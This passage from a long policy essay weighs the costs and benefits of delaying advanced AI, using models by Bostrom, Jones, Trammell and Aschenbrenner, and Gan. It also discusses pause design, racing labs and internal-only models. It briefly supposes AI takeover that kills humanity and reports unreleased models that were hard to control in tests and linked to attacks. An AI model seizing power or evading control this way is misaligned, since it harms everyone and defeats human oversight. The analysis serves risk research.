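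The same difference weakens the surgery analogy at much lower levels of risk. If eight billion people each had a separate operation with a 10 per cent death rate, about 800 million would die, and the other 7.2 billion would bury them, look after their children and find out what the surgeons did wrong. If everybody instead shared one operation with a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion, each person's chance of survival and the expected number of deaths would be the same. Bostrom's models treat the two cases alike, but a patient who agreed to the separate operation might have good reason to refuse the shared one, because she may have relied on other people outliving her.

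Hardly anyone who learned that she was about to die would take comfort in hearing that her children would die with her. This counts against a possible argument that dying together has a consolation because it leaves no orphans or widows.

Another reader tried to estimate how much this concern should change the launch date, by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this assumption lengthens the best wait in Bostrom's model from 8 months to 11 years and lowers average remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the model's formula, the longer wait would reduce the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19 per cent to about 6.

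## Does the answer change when growth and future generations count?

Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for waiting if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely and a world run by AI would be worth less than one run by people. Counting economic growth changes the answer less than one might expect, because on common assumptions extra wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, though longer lives can justify a large one. Faster growth might also make humanity safer, if most of the danger comes from technologies that already exist.

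### How much a delay loses

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 3 × 10¹³ possible lives. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second if computers could run human minds.

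However, a delay loses only a small part of the future, and extinction loses all of it. Suppose civilisation could last *L* years after settling space and has a chance *s* of getting that far. A delay of *D* years that raises this chance by one percentage point breaks even when

(*s* + 0.01) × (*L* − *D*) = *s* × *L*

If *L* is a billion years and *s* is 0.9, *D* is about 11 million years. Bostrom likewise says that a one-point cut in the risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about two chances in a billion. Counting the 124 million people who would die during those two years hardly changes the result. People now often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the forum entry *astronomical waste* notes, but Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

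The result depends on giving the same weight to lives in every century. If the future lost 1 per cent of its value for each year we postponed it, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify only about one year of delay. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, usually reject such discounting, since a person's happiness doesn't seem to matter less because she was born later.

But even people who count future generations should allow for later dangers. If humanity always faced a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and cutting today's risk by one percentage point would be worth about 11 years of delay. Bostrom's enormous figure therefore holds only if humanity eventually becomes very safe.

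Bostrom did not think the argument worked for everybody. He wrote that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age first. He took up this problem in his surgery model in 2026.

### Would AI leave the future empty?

Some accelerationists think nobody should base a decision about AI on effects so far in the future. Housing experts disagree about what a new law will do over the next twenty years, and no government would start a ruinous war for benefits a billion years away. Deaths from delay are easier to predict, so on this view they should carry more weight.

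Extinction is unusual, though, because we can be sure that a species that dies out this century will have no descendants in the next. It is harder to predict whether a delay would prevent extinction or only postpone it. Someone who considers only people now alive could accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points and refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. If about 68 million people a year died during the ten years and AI would have saved them all, the delay would lead to 680 million deaths, while a one-point cut in the risk would save about 82 million people on average.

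A second objection is that the future might still be populated even if AI killed all humans. Unlike an asteroid, which could leave no civilisation behind, the AI systems would still exist and might settle the galaxy. The deaths of eight billion people would be a disaster, but if the AIs had good lives, much of the future that Bostrom wanted to protect might survive.

Utilitarians count welfare equally regardless of species, so they can't assume that only a human future has value. To use Bostrom's argument in favour of delaying AI, they need another premise, for example that AIs would not be conscious or would create a worse world than people would. Accelerationists complain that advocates of delay rarely defend such a premise, and suspect them of merely preferring their own species.

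To add this to Bostrom's calculation, suppose a future run by AI would be worth *k* times as much as a future run by people, so that preventing a takeover saves 1 − *k* of the future's value. If *k* is 0.99, a one-point cut in the risk of takeover is still worth about 100,000 years of delay. If *k* is 1, preventing the takeover helps only people who already exist. If *k* is greater than 1, a strict utilitarian should apparently welcome the takeover. The conclusion depends much more on which future would be better than on how much better it would be.

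Defenders of delay argue that a human future would be better than one run by AIs, partly because our grandchildren will share our genes and much of our culture, and so will probably care about many of the things we care about. An accelerationist can answer that AIs learn from human writing, and that people disagree about values too. But an AI that seized power by killing everyone would probably not build a good civilisation, and people who took their time might design much better successors, whether human or artificial. This reply is more convincing than the first argument because it doesn't assume that humans matter more than machines.

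People could also use a delay to find out whether AIs are conscious and what they want. Accelerationists object that ignorance gives no reason to favour delay, since AI might have better values than ours and a delay might entrench ours. But a mistaken delay is easier to correct than human extinction, because people who remain in control can still hand power to AI later. This is another case of option value, although it disappears if those in control would never hand over power, whatever they learned.

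Other defenders appeal to what people now alive want. A couple may choose to have a baby instead of building a conscious robot, and they wrong no one by not building the robot. Likewise, people may want humanity to continue without owing anything to AIs that nobody has built. Accelerationists doubt this wish is very strong, since people save little for distant generations. But low saving is weak evidence, because one family's savings can do almost nothing for humanity's survival.

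A thought experiment gives the accelerationists better support. In it, everyone now alive can either have a happy century and die peacefully, leaving the world to conscious aliens, or have two miserable years and die painfully, leaving it to new humans. Most people would probably choose the happy century. That suggests they don't value the species above everything else, but they might still give up two years of medical progress to protect it.

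### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists have asked how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent in each year of use but also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. By the usual estimates, a year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since a 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life then cancels out a 10 per cent gain in consumption.

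How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so no amount of wealth can raise welfare above a certain ceiling.

1. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times consumption. This reaches 10 when *c* is about 55, after 40 years of using the AI. By then, the chance that it has killed everyone is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.
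2. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times consumption. This reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, after four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4 per cent.
3. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, people should stop at a multiple of 5. The average American is already past that point, so she should never start.

Poorer people might reasonably choose differently. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times consumption to somebody who consumes half the American average, so she would use the AI even if the danger were 2 per cent a year. The numbers for the danger are invented, as Jones says, but the calculation shows how two people could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to use the AI.

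Jones then considers an AI that poses a risk only once, at the start. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, including cases where AI halves the death rate or immediately makes consumption unlimited.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
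|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because welfare has a ceiling. Longer lives make a much larger difference. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year after allowing for births. Adding the 1 per cent death rate gives 2 per cent, so the future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of present welfare. If AI doubled life expectancy, the death rate would halve and the future would be worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. Since 50 is three quarters of 67, people could accept a 25 per cent risk for the longer lives alone. This supports the accelerationists' emphasis on medicine over prosperity, but only if AI does double life expectancy.

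Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. If γ is 2 and consumption becomes unlimited, lowering the discount rate from 1 to −0.45 per cent cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when the death rate stays the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because countless future people would live longer too.

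But the 91 per cent figure comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. With the same low discount rate, waiting 20 years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends his model to pauses. After its author corrected an error in the code, it also found that some pause was best in certain cases.

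### What safety is worth

Governments could also spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies commonly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than yearly American output per person, which is about $85,000.

In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. If only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If they also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the best spending would rise to 29.5 per cent of output.

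Those shares are enormous, over $4 trillion a year for the United States in the first case, and nobody knows whether safety researchers could use so much money well. Jones therefore tries ten million random combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of output, but it is zero in a third of the combinations. In his main case, for example, spending would not be worthwhile if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

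For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If people would give up that much for safety, lost growth would be a fairly weak objection to a short pause. The deaths of patients waiting for cures are a stronger objection, because they are the same kind of loss that the pause is meant to prevent.

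### When faster progress is safer

So far, a slower pace has meant lost money and lives but has not itself made a catastrophe more likely. It could if existing technologies are dangerous. Economists distinguish between state risks and transition risks (Goff, 2025). A state risk applies every year that a society stays at a given level of technology, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and ends once people have established the invention safely.

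Getting through the dangerous period faster reduces total state risk. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year for the next 40 years, until better technology removes it. The annual hazards add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. If technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 20 years and the chance of survival would be 90 per cent. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would never end and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

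In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) prove in general that speeding up all technology shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which lowers the total state risk if humanity is on the way to safety. If humanity isn't, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

They also give a reason to expect safety. Rich people gain little from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should give up more consumption for protection. If γ is greater than 1 and governments respond well, the hazard rises while a society is poor and falls once it is rich. In one simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year now and starts to fall around the middle of this century. Humanity in that simulation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance by 0.7 percentage points.

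That gain is valuable if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, but safer AI could easily be worth more. By the simulation's figures, a ten-year delay in technology would improve humanity's chances if it cut a separate 10 per cent risk from launching superintelligence to below about 9 per cent.

Transition risk, by contrast, depends on how many inventions humanity makes and how dangerous each one is. If humanity makes ten inventions, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of surviving them all is 82 per cent at any speed. Stopping after five would improve that chance, but slowing down would help only if it made each invention safer.

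Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ, to describe how the speed of progress affects risk. If the yearly hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, the total risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1, because faster progress also shortens the time spent exposed to the hazard. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises it by 41 per cent. Good safety policy could offset some or all of that increase, for example if one monitoring system protected people from many experiments at once.

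Real progress probably involves both kinds of risk. Let *v* be the speed of progress as a multiple of today's, and suppose the hazards add up to

0.2 ÷ *v* + 0.05 × *v*

The first part is state risk, and the second is transition risk with ζ equal to 2. The total is lowest, at 0.2, when progress is twice as fast as today. If we swap the two numbers, so that rushing new inventions is the main danger, the total is lowest at half of today's speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. But they acknowledge, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that the safest rate can be finite when experiments become more dangerous at higher speed. Neither result establishes whether AI is now progressing faster or slower than the safest rate.

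Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* goes further than the 2024 paper, suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. It compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends more time in danger. The comparison works for state risk, which builds up the longer we stay in a dangerous state. But if the danger lies in stepping from one rung to the next, climbing faster doesn't reduce it and may make a fall more likely.

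Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their main result assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up equally. If AI speeds up but treaties and safety research do not, the total risk can rise. In one of their examples, speeding up technology in this way makes catastrophe certain when survival had been possible. The productivity of safety research, which Gan treats as uncertain in a model of pacing, therefore matters here too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, and that it does not support Andreessen if he is read as opposing strict rules.

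The hope that wealth will bring safety is also questionable. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early version of the model treated consumption as the source of danger, when new technology seems a more likely cause. The 2024 version addresses this by letting technology itself raise the hazard. But it still assumes that governments choose the best balance of safety and consumption, which competition between companies could prevent. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk.

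The table compares the models' verdicts. The rows for Jones's 2023 model assume that γ is 2.

| Model | What it values | Main result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* | All possible future lives equally | A one-point cut in extinction risk is worth over 10 million years of delay | Wait if it makes humanity even slightly safer |
| The same, if AIs would have equally good futures | The welfare of people and AIs | Takeover costs the lives of people now alive, but not the value of the future | Decide by the effects on people now alive |
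| Bostrom's basic surgery model | Years of life for people now alive | If risk falls by 10% a year, launch when it reaches about 19% | Wait for years if the risk starts high |
| Jones, 10% growth | Mainly consumption | Accept a risk of up to 4.9% | Refuse most gambles |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | Consumption and longer lives | Accept a risk of up to 29% | Take some large gambles if waiting would not reduce the risk |
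| Jones, safety spending | Consumption and survival of people now alive | Spend 15.8% of output a year in the main case | Pay heavily for safety if the money works |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Humanity's survival | Faster progress shortens the dangerous period | Speed up all technology together |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, transition risk | Humanity's survival | Speed can raise, lower or not affect the total risk | Slow down if haste makes each step much more dangerous |

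## Would slowing AI be the cautious choice?

Whether slowing AI is the cautious choice depends on what we count as the status quo. Default caution puts the burden of proof on those who want a change, but AI is already changing quickly, so each side can accuse the other of wanting one. A pause would keep AI about as capable as it is now, but companies would have to stop building at their usual pace.

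Suppose a cautious official is considering a two-year halt to training more capable models. The table shows how her decision depends on what she wants to preserve.

| What she wants to keep | What counts as the change | Her verdict on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world, with the AI systems people already have | Building much more capable systems | Pause, unless companies can show that the next systems are safe enough |
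| Today's trend, in which AI improves every few months | The pause | Carry on, unless supporters can show that a pause is safe enough |
| Today's institutions, such as elections, courts and competing companies | Anything that would overwhelm or replace them | Accept a light pause, but refuse one that needs a far more powerful state |

Someone who wants to protect institutions has reasons to worry about both rapid AI progress and efforts to slow it. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If lawmakers are that slow, rapid progress could leave them governing technology that has already been replaced. But enforcing a worldwide halt would take a government strong enough to stop every laboratory, and that would also be a new kind of institution.

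Default caution relies on people having survived existing conditions. People have lived with today's AI systems, though not for long. They have also lived through several years of rapid improvement, but surviving the early part of a trend is poor evidence about the later part. A driver who has accelerated safely from 30 to 60 miles an hour has not learned that 120 is safe. The record is therefore a slight reason to choose today's world over today's trend as the baseline. However, nobody has lived through a worldwide halt to a technology this useful to companies and armies, so supporters of a pause can't treat the record of today's world as evidence that the pause itself would be safe. Omission bias doesn't clearly favour either side, because doing nothing means letting companies carry on for a minister, but leaving the next model untrained for an engineer.

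### Freezing AI would not freeze society

Even a perfectly enforced pause would not preserve today's world, because society would keep changing, as it did when countries burned more coal instead of building reactors. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* credits this point to Lewis Anslow, who criticises treating technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. If companies stopped improving AI tomorrow, businesses would still find new uses for existing models, propagandists could still use them to produce fake news, and artists, writers and office workers would still face pressure on their jobs. But society would go without the extra wealth from better AI, which could have paid for a basic income for people who lost work.

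This is a good objection to the view that a pause has no risks, but it doesn't show that carrying on is safer. Most of these problems would also continue without a pause. Fake news from existing models counts against a pause only if more advanced models would reduce it, and they might produce better fakes as easily as better ways to detect them. The essay accepts that either course could be more dangerous.

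### Harm or a missing benefit

People also disagree about whether a pause would harm those who die waiting for a cure or only fail to help them. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, an accelerationist wrote that anyone who blocks a cure for cancer harms the people who then die of it. An opponent replied that people sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency for refusing her a grant.

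The accelerationist answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because the government would forcibly stop people trying to help. The opponent agreed that stopping the surgeon would harm the patient, but argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms only the scientist, because other people have no right to discoveries she has not yet made.

Both comparisons fit some cases. A government that banned a vaccine already in the warehouse would be acting much like the gunman, since doctors know what the vaccine does and who needs it. Delaying a model that might discover a drug in ten years is more like the scientist's case. It is easier to call a delay a harm when the cure is closer and more certain.

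Whether a pause counts as harming people or as failing to help them matters because we usually demand a stronger justification for harm. Suppose a pause would lead to 2 million deaths by delaying cures and prevent 3 million deaths from the misuse of AI, and that a death we cause counts twice as much as one we fail to prevent. A government that regards the pause as harm will count the 2 million deaths as 4 million, compare that with 3 million, and let the companies carry on. If it regards the lost cures as a missing benefit, it will compare 2 million with 3 million and impose the pause. A company deciding whether to release the same technology would be causing the deaths from misuse, so it would compare 6 million with 2 million and wait.

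The label matters much less when the death tolls are far apart. If the pause prevented 30 million deaths, doubling the weight of the 2 million would not change the conclusion. The accelerationist in the discussion admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

### How a pause could go wrong

A pause is also an intervention, and its side effects may be as hard to foresee as those of a new technology. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. They include a recession, violence by extremists, and a backlash in which AI companies join forces to play down the risks. He acknowledges that a failed campaign could still do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research. He worries most about timing, power, what happens when the pause ends, whether it ends at all, and whether rivals take part.

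If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. The best answer is to tie the slowdown to the level of danger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple halt as a stopgap, followed eventually by a cap on risk. Outside assessors would work inside each company and estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government might limit that chance to 1 per cent a month. A company with strong evidence of safety could keep going. But nobody yet knows how to measure the risk reliably, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

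People who doubt that it is time to slow AI can still prepare for a slowdown. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues offer policies for governments that are unsure about slowing AI. Such preparation keeps options open with little downside, but someone still has to decide when to act.

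Enforcing a pause requires power, which people may abuse. Bostrom fears that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI into the armed forces, where the public would know less about it and a faction could use it to seize power. A worldwide ban without exemptions would avoid this, but the body enforcing it might become oppressive. The AI Futures Project notes that some rules are harder to abuse than others. If a rule required every company to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on published safety research, an official would find it harder to punish a company she dislikes than if the rule relied on a disputed estimate of risk.

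Advocates of regulation can also reply that a few companies already have too much power over the pace of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the head of the company winning the race to set the pace. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* likewise calls for democratic decisions about the pace of AI, rather than decisions by any one laboratory.

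A pause could also end with a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Manufacturers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so companies could use all of them at once when the pause ended. People would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. The AI Futures Project proposes reducing this danger by restarting development gradually, with most computing power still reserved for customers and safety research. It admits that companies might stockpile training data in the meantime.

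A temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer beside cold water, who always prefers to jump in a little later. They are also unlikely to be very old or very ill, so each new group may be content to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single authority controlled AI everywhere.

Advocates can answer that a pause should have an end date. Bostrom himself suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. But a fixed pause may end before the safety work is done, and waiting until AI is safe could mean pausing forever. A law could set an end date and require a new vote for any extension. People could still vote repeatedly to wait, but they would have to defend the decision each time.

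### Why rivals may not wait

If one country or company pauses, others may carry on. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. It estimates that if the leading country stopped completely, a rival would still catch up in about a year.

Keeping a model from the public may also delay defenders more than attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that it delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. His main example assumes that skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43, so after one year 61 per cent of the attackers would have one but only 50 per cent of the defenders. Commey doesn't conclude that companies should publish everything, because amateur criminals have few other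 sources and would gain a lot from publication, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The heads of two leading AI companies have said they would rather pause together. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two companies to explain why.

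1. Both companies improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop. A company that stops cannot restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has built.
2. Going further raises a company's profits. It also adds to the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good.
3. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 5 per cent and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, a company will continue whatever its rival does.
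4. When the danger grows larger than the gain, each company would like to stop, but only if the other does too.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond the point where the danger outweighs the gain, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If it takes long enough for each to find out, both may keep racing because neither expects the other to follow in time, in which case disaster is certain.

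Trust matters too, because a rival might be reckless enough never to stop. If each company strongly suspects this of the other, both race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, two sensible companies will very probably stop. Faster detection can make an agreement harder at first, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first.

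The model supports inspections more than promises, and some current proposals include inspections. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in legislation, one of which would place evaluators inside companies with employee-level access. But inspections alone would not make the companies stop early enough for everyone else, because companies in the model care only about their own profits and would count the deaths of eight billion people as no worse than the end of the business.

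### Keeping a model inside the company

A company can also delay the release of a system while continuing to develop it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. People at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

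OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. The events of 2026 support Anthropic's claim about internal models, since unreleased models were behind some of the worst incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. We can't tell from anonymous sources how common these fears are among the companies' thousands of employees, but the evidence for the incidents doesn't depend on those sources.

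Withholding a model can delay its benefits to patients while still exposing the public to some of the danger. The company may also use the model to build a stronger one. Directors considering a two-year delay therefore also have to decide what the company will do with the model in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies wait at least nine months after they finish training a model before using it for AI research. This would largely reverse the order in which people get access, since the public would probably be using most models before those models helped to build their successors.

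### What a delay must achieve

Delay is useful only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Delaying all AI by a year would lead to about 6.2 million deaths if AI would prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, and about 43 million if it would prevent 70 per cent. A catastrophe could kill 8.2 billion people. If we count every death equally and consider only people now alive, the delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent may easily believe that a year's delay would do this, but someone who puts it at 0.05 per cent should reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives on average than the delay would lose.

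Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so he rejects the comparison to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. If the chance were fixed, a delay would postpone the risk without reducing it, and would also postpone the cures AI could bring.

Gan works out how much progress safety researchers would have to make during a delay. He asks whether a government could promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how late any AI advance arrives. In his scenario, AI progresses from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The government caps the risk at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and allows a 12-month delay.

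1. Without safety research, merely running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows.
2. Researchers must therefore halve the danger almost six times.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety, Gan estimates that each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months.
4. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay.
5. If research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57 per cent, as productive as he estimates, they will run out of time. The government then cannot keep both promises, whatever rules it writes.

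Even 57 per cent may not be enough, because somebody also has to develop the AI. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research, then following the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This plan fulfils both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as he estimates. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

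The 13 per cent understates the early loss, because customers would get no services for the first 30 months. A hospital would lose the AI tools it already had, which most supporters of a slowdown don't want. A gentler plan would begin with seven and a half months of safety research, followed by development with some services for customers. If research is as productive as Gan estimates, this plan would also leave a risk of 8 per cent, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent over five years. Neither loss figure includes deaths from delayed cures.

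The inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. He derived the productivity of safety research from the same group's guess that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 per cent. In surveys, AI researchers put the risk much lower, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the 57 and 69 per cent thresholds if the government lowers its cap in proportion. Nobody knows whether actual safety research is above or below those thresholds.

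If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that limits computing power for development and stretches the 18 months to 30. Without useful safety research, this rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because state risk builds up while companies spend longer with each dangerous system. A complete one-year halt at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even without useful safety research, because companies return with more chips and pass through the dangerous stages faster. That result depends on the extra speed not making each step much more dangerous, an assumption disputed by people who fear a sudden leap.

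Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and pause near the end. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause for safety research works best right at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Early research protects people from every later system, and pausing is less dangerous while the systems are weak. Starting later is better if researchers become three times as productive by working with stronger systems and half of what they learned earlier stops being useful. Even then, delaying the pause by about nine months reduces the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

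Companies could also do more safety research without slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety research only from the share that serves customers. AI would advance on its original schedule, and customers would lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the 18 months. In the same scenario, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. It avoids many of the dangers of a pause because the company keeps its lead over its rivals. But if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, a year of delay would leave a far lower risk.
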